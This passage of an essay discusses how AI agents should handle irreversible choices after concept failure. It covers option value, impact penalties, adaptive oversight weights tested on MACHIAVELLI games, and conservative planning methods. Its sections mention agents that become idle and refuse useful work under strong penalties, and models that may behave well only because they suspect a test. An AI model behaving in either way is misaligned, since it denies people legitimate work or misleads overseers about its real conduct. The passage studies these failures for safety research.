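- **Drain now:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
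- **Wait and learn the answer:** 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, because the town drains the wetland only if that turns out to be safe.
- **Wait and learn nothing:** 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, because the town makes the same gamble a year later.

The town can expect to do much better by waiting than by draining the wetland now, provided it learns the answer. Draining now would still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 1.2 is more than zero.

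*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates two ways that economists measure this advantage. The value of learning, given that the town waits, is 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. The net gain from waiting rather than draining now is 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. The net gain is more convenient for deciding, because the town should wait whenever it is positive. The value of learning is useful for setting a budget, because it is the most the town should pay to wait for the answer.

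The $4.8 million is also the 40% chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the $12 million loss. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) derives the general rule that the extra hurdle for an irreversible act is the expected loss in cases where people would later want to reverse it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same reasoning to companies, which should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

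Graham-Tomasi also considers land that people can develop in part. If they expect to learn more, they should never develop more at the start than they otherwise would, and they should often develop less. Similarly, an agent with 1,000 old files to clear could delete only the ones it is surest about and leave the rest until somebody checks them.

### Delay pays only if understanding arrives

The town gains nothing from delay itself. If it expects to know no more next year than it does now, it should drain the wetland now or decide never to drain it.

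The town may not know whether an answer will come. If the chance of one is q, waiting is worth 0.2 + 4.8q, which is more than 1.2 only if q is above about 21%. Waiting for an imperfect study can also be better than draining now. If the study is equally accurate whether or not draining is safe, and the town acts on the result, it has to be right more than about 65% of the time.

The answer also has to be able to change the decision. If the two possible outcomes were gains of $10 million and $2 million, the town would drain the wetland either way, so learning which one to expect would be worth nothing. Graham-Tomasi makes the related point that the prospect of learning should not affect a decision if people cannot find out that it was wrong.

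This is a serious problem after concept failure, because studying the program on the server cannot supply the answer. People can still decide what they want "harm no one" to cover. They might consult experts, compare similar cases or adopt a company policy, and their considered decision could be much better than the agent's guess. But somebody has to take on the job of making that decision. Before an agent accepts a loss to gain time, it should therefore know who will use that time and when they expect to finish.

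On the server, the irreversible event happens unless the agent acts, so the agent has to spend money to wait. Renewing the lease until the overseer replies costs $160. Suppose the company would consider it a $20,000 loss if the program were erased and the company later decided it should have been protected. Renewing is then worthwhile if the chance of that decision is above 0.8%, since 0.008 × $20,000 = $160.

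That calculation assumes that the overseer will decide when they reply. If they reply that they don't know either, the lease keeps costing $960 a day. A month of deliberation would cost $28,800, more than the loss the company was trying to avoid. Renewing the lease makes sense if the wait is short and has a definite end. Otherwise, the agent should pause the program and save its state. If storage costs $2 a month, $160 pays for more than six years of storage.

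### Waiting can be irreversible too

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. But decision-makers can't always freeze everything that matters, and Sunstein (2008) argues that they often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

Climate policy is the main example. The judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions now buys an option to slow warming more cheaply later, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. But companies can't recover the money they spend on replacing power plants, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other lasting risks. Uncertainty about the climate could therefore support either more investment now or less. Sunstein thinks the likely losses from warming justify the investment, but he bases this on a comparison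 of the losses on both sides, since irreversibility alone doesn't settle the question.

Suppose the builder in the wetland case might leave during the year and never return. If the chance of this is 25%, waiting and learning is worth 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 3.5, and the town should still wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth only 0.2, and the town should act now. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 63%. Any harm that occurs while an agent is idle also reduces the value of waiting in this calculation.

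Some irreversible losses are not worth avoiding. Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every act is irreversible, including an afternoon spent playing tennis. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for a special principle to prevent it. Irreversibility is a reason for extra caution only when the harm is serious. An agent that stopped before every permanent change would stop even before adding a line to a log it cannot edit.

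Precautions can also do permanent damage. Sunstein (2006) warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. For example, an agent might use the only backup storage to save the program, leaving the company nowhere to copy its customer records. If the company then lost those records as a result, the precaution would have been a mistake, even though each step looked careful.

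Some losses are also hard to include in the calculation. Sunstein argues that when people object to the extinction of a species, they often mean that they would lose something unique, which they don't value in the way they value money. The same objection applies to the $20,000 figure for the program. A company that rejects the figure could instead adopt a rule, such as never erasing a program of this kind without a saved copy. It would still face a tradeoff over how much to spend on storage, but it wouldn't have to name a price at which it would erase a person.

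### Moral option value

Some philosophers apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole. Nobody knows whether the long-term future will contain more good than bad, and people disagree about what counts as good. If humanity survives, later generations may understand these questions better and can change course, whereas extinction is permanent. These philosophers argue that survival therefore has moral option value, even for someone who is unsure whether the future will be good. The same reasoning counts against other permanent commitments, such as locking in one generation's values.

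Critics reply that the option is least likely to work in the futures that most need it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out that the inhabitants of a dystopia would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and act together to end it. For example, the rulers of a cruel society might not want to change it, and their victims might be unable to.

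Suppose, using the wetland numbers, that the future has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −12, while extinction is worth 0. If nobody can ever change course, survival has an expected value of 1.2. If people in every bad future recognized the problem and stopped the harm, survival would be worth 6. If they managed this in only 5% of bad futures, it would be worth 1.44, so the option to change course would add just 0.24.

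An option can have negative value, because people may misuse it. If people also wrongly gave up 5% of the good futures, they would lose 0.3, more than the 0.24 they gained. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, calls the option value of avoiding extinction "neither clearly positive, nor big", and notes that doing nothing is also a choice.

Defenders can fairly reply that humanity doesn't have to end itself to use the option. It only has to correct its worst mistakes, which seems more achievable and makes the 5% look pessimistic. But the critics are right that keeping an option open is useful only if someone will be able and willing to use it. Likewise, if nobody is responsible for reviewing the saved program, it could sit in storage until the company closes its account, and pausing it would only have postponed the deletion.

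### Choosing the penalty weight

Option value helps when the designer can list the outcomes and estimate their chances. Impact regularization is for cases where the designer can't, so λ has to replace the whole calculation. Lindner and colleagues cite a suggestion from Turner and colleagues that λ roughly expresses how badly the designer thinks they may have misspecified the reward. On that reading, λ should be high after concept failure, but nobody has a formula for how high. λ also has to convert units of impact into units of reward. If a designer starts counting reward in cents rather than dollars, λ must become 100 times larger to have the same effect.

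Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. To see how this can go wrong, suppose an agent has to free up space on a shared drive. It can delete all the old files, which earns 10 points and causes 5 units of deviation, or compress them, which earns 3 points and causes 1.4 units. Doing nothing scores 0.

| λ | Delete (10 − 5λ) | Compress (3 − 1.4λ) | What the agent does |
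|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | −3 | −0.64 | Nothing |
| 2.2 | −1 | −0.08 | Nothing |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | Compresses the files |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.48 | Deletes the files |

The agent compresses the files only if λ is between about 1.94 and 2.14. A designer who starts at 3 and lowers λ in steps of 0.4 tries 3, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8. The agent does nothing at the first three settings and deletes everything at 1.8.

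Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this, imagining a designer who lowers the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then takes a step that goes past the safe range into dangerous behavior. Smaller steps reduce the risk, but the designer doesn't know in advance how narrow the range is. In a simulation, a designer who sees the agent delete the files at 1.8 can easily go back and try 2.0, where the agent will compress them instead. With real files, the designer would discover the problem only after the agent had deleted them.

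There may also be no safe range of λ. Suppose the measured deviation from compressing the files is 1.6 units instead of 1.4. That small increase is enough to rule out this harmless plan at every λ, because compression now earns less per unit of deviation than deletion does (1.875 points versus 2). The agent deletes the files if λ is below 2 and does nothing if it is above 2.

A cap on deviation works better in this case. If the designer tells the agent to earn as much as it can while causing no more than 2 units of deviation, it compresses the files whether that causes 1.4 units or 1.6. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can act as such a limit, since in optimization theory each weight corresponds to some constraint. But when an agent chooses among a few separate plans, a cap can select a plan that no weight would. The designer still has to pick a number, though "change no more than 20 files"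 is easier to judge than a λ of 2.

A cap on the task reward also prevents an agent from making a large change to earn a large reward. Without one, even with λ at 3, an agent would accept 200 units of deviation for 1,000 points, because 1,000 − 600 is still positive. Armstrong and Levinstein set the cap at a level the AI can get close to without much difficulty.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also suggests keeping the general penalty high and exempting the particular effect that people want. In its example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still count as having almost no impact. Because both are actually on, the laser hits and deflects the asteroid.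 This method requires people to know which large effect they want. After concept failure they often don't, and exempting the wrong effect would remove the protection where it was most needed.

### Why penalties make agents idle

Some environments are so sensitive that any action changes a great deal. A delivery robot that crosses a busy street delays a few drivers, and the effects spread until traffic across the district differs in thousands of small ways, as in the paralysis argument. If the deviation measure counts all these differences, the robot incurs a large penalty for ordinary movement.

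Suppose that such side effects add 20 units to both plans for the shared drive, because any change to it triggers a chain of automatic updates. Deleting the files now scores 10 − 25λ and compressing them scores 3 − 21.4λ. The agent deletes the files if λ is below 0.4 and does nothing if it is above. The plans' side effects still differ by 3.6 units, but that is now small compared with the total, and there is no longer any value of λ at which the agent would compress the files.

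Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma. In a sensitive environment, a penalty strong enough to prevent harm also stops the agent from doing anything. They note that the problem is smaller when only unusual actions have large effects. If firing a weapon has large effects but driving does not, a penalty can stop the agent from firing while leaving it free to drive.

Better prediction makes the idleness worse, because an agent is penalized only for changes it can foresee, and one with an excellent model of the city can foresee its effects on traffic. Making the agent worse at prediction would also make it worse at avoiding real harm. Designers can instead describe the world more coarsely, for example by recording the average journey time rather than the position of every car. That helps with small disturbances, but not when a small cause has a large effect, and an advanced system might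 replace the coarse description with a finer one of its own. The designer needs a measure that treats a slight change in the weather differently from a hurricane, which again requires judging which changes matter.

An idle agent may appear to pass a safety test. Designers who see no side effects should therefore also check that the agent did some work and that any failure to act caused no harm.

### Adjusting the weight during operation

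Overman and Bayati don't try to find the right λ in advance. Their system of overseers changes λ after every step:

λ ← λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the outcome was, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. The agent becomes much more cautious after each full loss and then slowly becomes less cautious, taking 19 harmless steps to cancel the increase.

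#### The condition and the guarantee

The method works only if the agent has a cautious alternative that causes no loss in each situation, and a high enough λ makes it choose that alternative. Suppose a risky action is worth 6 points more to the agent than the cautious one. If the overseers' ratings of the two actions differ by a total of 3, a λ of 2 is enough. If the ratings differ by only 0.1, λ has to reach 60. If the overseers can't tell the two actions apart, no λ is high enough to cancel the risky action's advantage.

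Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ* the weight above which the agent always takes the cautious action. Provided that λ₀ isn't far above λ*, the average loss after t steps is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / t.

The guarantee follows because λ goes up whenever the loss exceeds α, but can never rise more than one adjustment above λ*. Above λ*, the agent causes no losses, so λ falls again. The total loss in excess of α therefore can't be more than the distance λ can rise, divided by η. This argument doesn't depend on which situations the agent meets, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them.

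However, the guarantee takes many steps to become useful. With λ* at 2 and λ₀ at 0, the limit on the average loss is 26% after 100 steps, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. If the designer starts λ at 2 instead, the limit after 100 steps is only 6%. It seems better to start with too much caution and let the rule reduce it, although a designer who doesn't know λ* has to guess how high to start.

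The rule also needs a lower limit of zero on λ. Without one, a long run of harmless steps could make λ negative, and the agent would then be rewarded for departing from the cautious action. Overman and Bayati impose this limit in one of their experiments, and it does not weaken the guarantee.

#### Results

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two of the MACHIAVELLI text games. The player was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overseers were five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each rating a different quality such as honesty or fairness. The loss counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond what the least harmful available choice would have caused. Each result is an average over 10 runs of 100 steps.

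| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came fairly close to their targets. They were slightly too high at the strictest setting, as expected when runs last only 100 steps and start with λ at 0. The amount of reward lost to caution depended on the game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% cut violations by about 40% with no clear loss of reward, while in *Pendragon Rising* the same target reduced reward by about a fifth. In a separate test on software problems, the rate of harmful changes also stayed close to the target.

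In the games, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every available choice, and the system used those counts both to calculate the loss and to pick the cautious action. The losses were therefore always visible, and the cautious action was safe by definition. An agent working in a company would seldom have either advantage.

Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive rule with a fixed weight in a simulated landscape where an agent could harm wildlife by moving. Animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both methods caused harm in about the same share of steps (22.9% for the adaptive rule, 22.5% for the fixed weight), the adaptive agent earned more reward, 70 against 62. In sample walks through a winter landscape, the fixed-weight agent once stood still for 33 steps, although there was little to harm.

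In the sample walks, however, the adaptive agent did less harm than the other in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total was slightly higher. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a good trade because the agent explored almost twice as much ground. That may be right for this landscape, but it means that α works like an allowance. When conditions become safer, the agent takes more risks until its harm is close to the target again.

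### What an average rate leaves out

Allowing some average loss is reasonable when people can repair the harm. If an agent formats 5% of its reports badly, someone can fix them, and the other 95% may well be worth the trouble. But an agent that erased one person and 19 useless files would also meet a 5% target. And because the loss can't exceed 1, a catastrophe counts no more than any other full loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

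Setting α to 0 would keep the weight λ from ever falling, but an agent that started with λ at 0 could still cause 20 full losses before λ reached 2. Only a high starting weight prevents the first loss, so the designer would again have to choose λ in advance.

The method also depends on somebody observing the losses. Overman and Bayati prove that the method can tolerate random errors and delays in these observations. A delay of up to D steps adds D/t to the limit, which is large at the start but small for long runs. An observer who consistently underestimates the harm is more dangerous, because the resulting error can be permanent.

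After concept failure, it may be impossible to tell whether an action caused a loss, as when the agent on the server erases the program. A system that recorded "no known harm" as 0 would lower λ, and the agent would become bolder with every program it erased. Recording undecided cases as full losses would be safer, though it would make the agent overcautious if most of them are harmless. Raising λ also helps only if the cautious action is actually safe. It protects the program if the designer has chosen pausing the program and saving its state as that action, but if the designer has chosen doing nothing, it makes the lease more certain to lapse.

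A designer could reasonably let λ adjust automatically when the possible mistakes are ones people can see and repair, such as a misplaced file or an unnecessary message. Erasing the program calls for a fixed rule that applies no matter how well the agent has behaved before. The agent must first save a complete copy or get permission from someone who knows what it is about to erase.

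## When "reversible" and "status quo" lose their meaning too

A rule that the agent must save a complete copy before deleting anything works only if people know what a complete copy contains. They know this for a spreadsheet, but for a program that may be a person, the meanings of "complete" and "copy" are as uncertain as the meaning of "person", so the default can fail for the same reason as the instruction it replaced.

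### Which features have to be the same

An act is reversible only with respect to the features that someone has chosen to track. A restored spreadsheet may have a new timestamp and a new place on the disk, but people still call it the same spreadsheet because the figures they care about match.

Armstrong and Levinstein make this choice explicit by picking a long list of variables and treating two possible worlds as the same if every variable has the same value in both. They need the list because no exactly described world could occur both with their AI switched on and with it switched off, whatever the AI did. In a fine enough description, both acting and failing to act change the world completely.

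Too short a list hides what matters. The table shows how the verdict on the server changes as the description gets longer.

| What the description records | Pausing for 10 hours, then restarting | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Free disk space and the services employees use | Reversible | Reversible |
| Also the program's code and memories | Reversible | Irreversible |
| Also the hours during which the program ran | Irreversible | Irreversible |
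| Every bit and clock on the server | Irreversible | Irreversible, as is doing nothing |

Technical knowledge of servers isn't enough for a designer to determine which row is right. Choosing the second row over the third means deciding that the program's memories matter and its lost time does not, and that is part of the unsettled question.

Armstrong and Levinstein would instead use millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the night-time brightness at the South Pole, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The variables don't need a clear meaning. One could be the signal on a particular wire at a stock exchange, which might carry only noise in a world without stock exchanges. This is a plausible way to detect an AI taking over the world, but it gives little protection to a single program, because deleting one program has no noticeable effect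 on variables like the brightness at the South Pole.

The description can also change while the agent is working. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI whose concept of lying rests on one picture of physics and applies differently once the AI adopts another. An agent might likewise start by identifying the program with its saved file, then learn more and identify it with the running process. It would then count a pause as irreversible when it had earlier counted it as reversible, although nothing on the server had changed. Armstrong and Levinstein have a related worry about an AI that calculates its own penalty. If the penalty is defined by the output of a particular box, the AI can change the penalty by altering the box.

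### Five options under three interpretations

Pausing a file for 10 hours does not harm it. A person might experience the same pause like general anesthesia, waking with the same memories but having missed 10 hours they could not get back. Nobody has asked the program for the consent that patients normally give before anesthesia.

Undoing a copy may mean deleting a person, and the loss grows as the original and the copy form different memories. Even a backup that never runs might count as a second person if being a person depends on stored information rather than activity.

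Suppose the company takes three interpretations seriously. The program could be ordinary software. It could be a person who survives wherever the memories survive. Or it could be a person who exists only while this particular process runs, in which case restarting a saved state would create someone else. The table shows whether people could fully undo each option when the overseer replies, assuming the company already pays for any extra storage or machine.

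| Option | Ordinary software | Person who survives in the memories | Person who is the running process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the lease lapse | No, the data are gone | No, the person is gone | No, the person is gone |
| Renew the lease | No, the $160 is gone | No, the $160 is gone | No, the $160 is gone |
| Pause and save | Yes | No, 10 hours are lost | No, the person has ended |
| Copy and leave running | Yes | No, one set of new memories is lost | No, there has been a second person |
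| Delete | No, the data are gone | No, the person is gone | No, the person is gone |

A strict designer might count an act as reversible only if it is reversible under every interpretation that people still take seriously. No option in the table meets this standard. The agent can't comply by doing nothing either, because the lease would lapse. Carlsmith notes the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions, which give no guidance when every option violates at least one of them. A "null action" that was always safe would avoid the difficulty, but there is none in the server case.

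The designer could make renewal permissible by ignoring small sums of money. That seems sensible, but it is a judgment about what matters, and it helps only if the hosting company agrees to extend the lease. Adding an interpretation can only remove options from the permitted list. The designer can restore some by dropping an interpretation, but dropping the running-process view already answers part of the question the default was supposed to leave open.

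The strict rule still works as an alarm. When no option passes it, the agent knows that it can't avoid making a choice, and it should tell its overseer.

### Minimizing the worst loss

If every option might be irreversible, the agent can instead compare how bad each would be. The simplest cautious method is to find each option's loss under every interpretation and choose the option whose worst loss is smallest.

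Suppose that ending a person counts as a loss of 100, 10 lost hours as 5, and $160 as 2. Renewing the lease leads to a loss of at most 2. Pausing leads to a loss of 100 if the person is the running process, so the agent renews.

This method ignores probabilities, so one far-fetched interpretation can overturn the result. Suppose someone suggests that the program is a person who is in distress whenever it runs, and that 10 hours of this would count as a loss of 120. The worst loss from renewing is now 120, while the worst from pausing is still 100, so the agent won't renew, even if the company thinks the suggestion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

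The worst loss from deleting the program is also 100, so the method now rates deleting and pausing as equally good, although pausing is far better if the person survives in the memories. Comparing the second-worst losses would break the tie in favor of pausing. But the designer would still need a single scale for money, lost time and lives, and people who disagree about what the program is may not agree on that scale.

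### Mixing the candidate goals

Armstrong suggests a gentler approach, in which an AI serves several candidate goals at once. Suppose that people train an AI on videos of happy humans. The videos fit the goal "make humans happy", with reward R₁, and the goal "make videos of happy humans", with reward R₂. One conservative mixture of the two is

log R₁ + log R₂.

An AI that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of R₁ and R₂ makes a lot of pointless videos, but it also makes a lot of people happy. It can't abandon either goal, because the sum falls without limit as either reward approaches zero. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product R₁ × R₂.

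Let R₁ be the value of each option if the program on the server is ordinary software, and R₂ the value of each option if the program is a person.

| Option | R₁ | R₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause and save | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| Renew the lease | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The agent's choice to pause the program seems a fair compromise, but it depends on where the designer sets zero on the R₂ scale. Adding 100 to every R₂ score leaves the differences between the options unchanged, so an agent that maximized an ordinary average would choose the same option as before. The products, however, become 1,000 for deleting, 954 for pausing and 220 for renewing, so this agent deletes the program. The mixture protects the program only if the designer has already decided that losing a person is bad enough to score zero.

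### Pessimism about how the world works

Both of these methods need somebody to list the interpretations. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that avoids new kinds of failure without a list of bad outcomes. It has many models of how the world works, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. At each step, it does the following:

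1. It collects the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability, for example 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It chooses the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. It lets a mentor act instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if the lowest figure is zero for every plan.

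Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a wide class of events that have never happened, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause the event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

For any event E in the class, the proof uses one of the agent's models that matches the true world exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before then can make this model less probable relative to the true one, because both make the same predictions. If β is large enough to include this model, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

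The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world, and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of that. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, the designer needs a β of 0.99999 to keep the chance of failure at or below 1%.

This approach has an advantage after concept failure, when the company may not know which definition of "ending a person" it will eventually adopt. With a high enough β, the agent avoids being the first to end a person under any of the likely definitions, provided that a reasonably simple computer program could check, from the record of the agent's actions and observations, whether each definition has been met.

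However, the theorem protects only against unprecedented events, and the agent has been removing unused programs for some time. If a broad definition of "person" includes any program it has removed, the agent has already ended a person under that definition, and the theorem does not cover the next one.

The pessimistic agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. These results require that the mentor respond at once and that the true world be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models. They cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which a more extreme kind of worst-case planning did more harm than good.

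### Avoiding features the designer never considered

A robot can also be cautious about what its designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, and it may drive straight in if it takes the reward literally.

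Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the places she had in mind. It works out which true goals would have made that reward a good choice there. The test maps had no lava, so goals that penalize, ignore or reward lava all fit equally well. The robot can be fairly confident about grass but not about lava, so it plans for the worst of the goals that fit and goes around the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible goals.

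In simulated maps that were 5% lava, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on software that sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. The software sometimes labeled lava as a target, which hurt the literal robot's performance. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer Alice's goals from behavior planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to find a goal that fit and to judge how uncertain to be about it.

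Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Missing some gold may be acceptable if the robot also avoids lava. The server is a harder case because all five of the agent's options, including doing nothing, affect the program.

There is also a less obvious difficulty with planning for the worst case. Suppose the agent has to choose between renewing the lease and pausing the program, and two goals fit its instructions. Under the first, renewing is better by 50 because pausing might end a person. Under the second, pausing is better by 2 because it saves money. The agent measures each option against a reference point that scores zero under both goals:

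- If the reference is renewing, pausing scores −50 or +2, so its worst score is −50. The agent renews.
- If the reference is pausing, renewing scores +50 or −2, so its worst score is −2. The agent pauses.

The method picks whichever option is the reference, unless the other is better under both goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this effect and compared several reference points. If the robot's starting position scores zero, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. If its typical behavior in training scores zero, it tries to do what it did there. Training behavior worked best in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. So a designer who hoped this method would replace a default still has to choose one as the reference point.

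### Acting only on clear cases

An agent could instead apply each concept only where it clearly fits. If its employer approved deleting old logs and temporary downloads, the agent would delete only things that closely resemble them. The program doesn't resemble either, so the agent would leave it alone.

Reading a concept narrowly makes an agent safer only when the concept grants permission. If the agent also reads "harm no one" narrowly, the instruction protects only clear cases of persons, and the program is not a clear case. A cautious designer would narrow the permissions and widen the prohibitions. The agent would then be forbidden to touch many things, and would have no guidance when leaving them alone destroys them.

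The agent also needs a way to tell which cases are alike. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that works out what "low impact" means by assuming another AI is off, then has to apply the concept when the other AI is on. One concept that fits the first case perfectly is "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". People reject this as artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule out such concepts in general. They compare the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a common version, something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined by then, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

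Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, offers some reassurance that unclear cases often matter less. If people value life and find a self-replicating pattern in a simulation, the features that make it a doubtful case of life probably also make it less valuable to them. That is often true, but assuming it about the program would be dangerous. The program is an unclear case because the concept of a person developed around human beings, and that is no evidence that losing the program would matter less.

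### Extending concepts or rejecting dangerous options

All five methods require the designer to decide how a concept applies to a new case, by choosing the interpretations, the zero point, the models or the standard of resemblance. Problems like these support Armstrong's view that an AI should learn to extend human concepts to new situations at least as well as people do. On this view, every default already extends some concept, usually crudely and without scrutiny, so it would be better to learn to extend concepts well than to look for a default that avoids extending them.

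Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks an AI that follows instructions can be safe even if its concepts aren't exactly human. It mainly has to recognize and reject dangerous options, such as deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown. An AI that reshapes the whole future according to slightly wrong values, by contrast, could produce a world that people consider worthless.

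Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in photographs. An image classifier may rely on strange features and fail on pictures designed to fool it, yet still label most new photographs correctly. Finding the most catlike image is a much harder test of its concept of a cat, because the search favors images that exploit flaws in that concept.

Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Two honest people would disagree about some odd cases too, but that alone is no reason to expect either to lie in the next unusual situation. The AI uses the concept to rule out dishonest options, then chooses among the rest on other grounds rather than looking for the most honest act possible.

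This is a strong argument when the filter leaves at least one good option. An agent with a slightly strange concept of reversibility could still avoid one of the worst mistakes by refusing to delete the program. But a filter that checks only commands would let the lease lapse, just as the approval gate would. Carlsmith recognizes a general version of this problem, often called the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an AI barred from one harmful route finds a similar one that the prohibition misses. Carlsmith also doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea. An AI that gives a prohibition too little weight breaks it under pressure, and one that gives it too much becomes obsessed with avoiding any risk of breaking it.

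Carlsmith does think that AIs will sometimes need to extend concepts well. The main example in his essay on philosophy is manipulation. A very capable AI could predict how a person will respond to each way of putting something, so it would constantly have to judge where informing people ends and manipulating them begins. It couldn't always ask, because people might not understand the situation, there might not be time, or the wording of the question might determine the answer. The agent on the server faces the last two problems.

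Carlsmith therefore suggests working in stages. Developers would first build AIs that reject plainly dangerous options, then use those AIs to help work out how AIs should handle the subtler questions. Carlsmith admits that people could already be open to manipulation by the AIs helping them in the first stage.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rejecting dangerous options is enough when at least one option is acceptable under every interpretation that people take seriously. When no option is, someone has to extend a concept to cover the case, and the agent has to do it if the overseer doesn't reply before the deadline.

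#### What evidence would favor either side

Researchers could train several models on slightly different concepts of "reversible" that agree about ordinary files and databases, then test them on programs with memories. If every model refused to delete such a program and they disagreed only about whether to pause it or renew the lease, this would support Carlsmith's view. If some models readily deleted it, small differences in the concept would look dangerous, and extending the concept well to new cases would matter more. Carlsmith has asked for arguments that rejecting dangerous options is this fragile and has not yet seen a good one.

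It would also help to know how often agents face cases where no option is acceptable under every plausible interpretation. A company can keep someone on call to decide these cases if they come up once in 100,000 tasks, but if they come up once in 50, its agents will often have to extend concepts themselves.

A third kind of evidence could come from giving several groups of people the same hard case in different words, with plenty of time to discuss it. An AI would have something definite to aim for if the groups reached similar conclusions, but if their answers still depended on the wording, it would be unclear what extending the concept "well" meant. As Carlsmith observes, even agreement would not prove that people were right, because ethics has no experiment to check their answers against.

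Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count current models' bad behavior in new situations as evidence and ignore their good behavior. That criticism seems fair. But most of the good behavior comes from situations in which a model could not have done much damage, and a model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Good behavior in either case doesn't reliably show what the model would do when a mistake would be permanent.

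### When a temporary default becomes permanent

Suppose the agent pauses the program, and the overseer replies that the question is too difficult and that the program should stay paused for now. A year later, it is still in storage. The overseer has left the company, nobody remembers why the file matters, and the current servers can't run it. Nobody is going to restart the program, even though no one ever decided to end it. If the program is a person who survives in its memories, that person has now lost 8,760 hours instead of 10.

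Defaults also become permanent through repetition. After the company has paused 500 such programs, pausing is the normal procedure, and anyone who wants to restart one has to argue against the status quo. Even a pessimistic agent like Cohen and Hutter's would lose a reason for caution, because their theorem no longer protects against pausing a possible person once the agent's mentor has set a precedent by doing it.

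Each use of a default should therefore have a review date and a named person responsible for the review. The designer also has to specify what happens if nobody does the review. The default only delays deletion if the system then erases the saved program, and the date has no effect if the pause continues automatically. It would be better for a missed review to inconvenience the company, for example by stopping the agent from removing any more programs until someone has looked at the case. The company then has a reason to decide while there are still people who know what the file is and machines that can run it.
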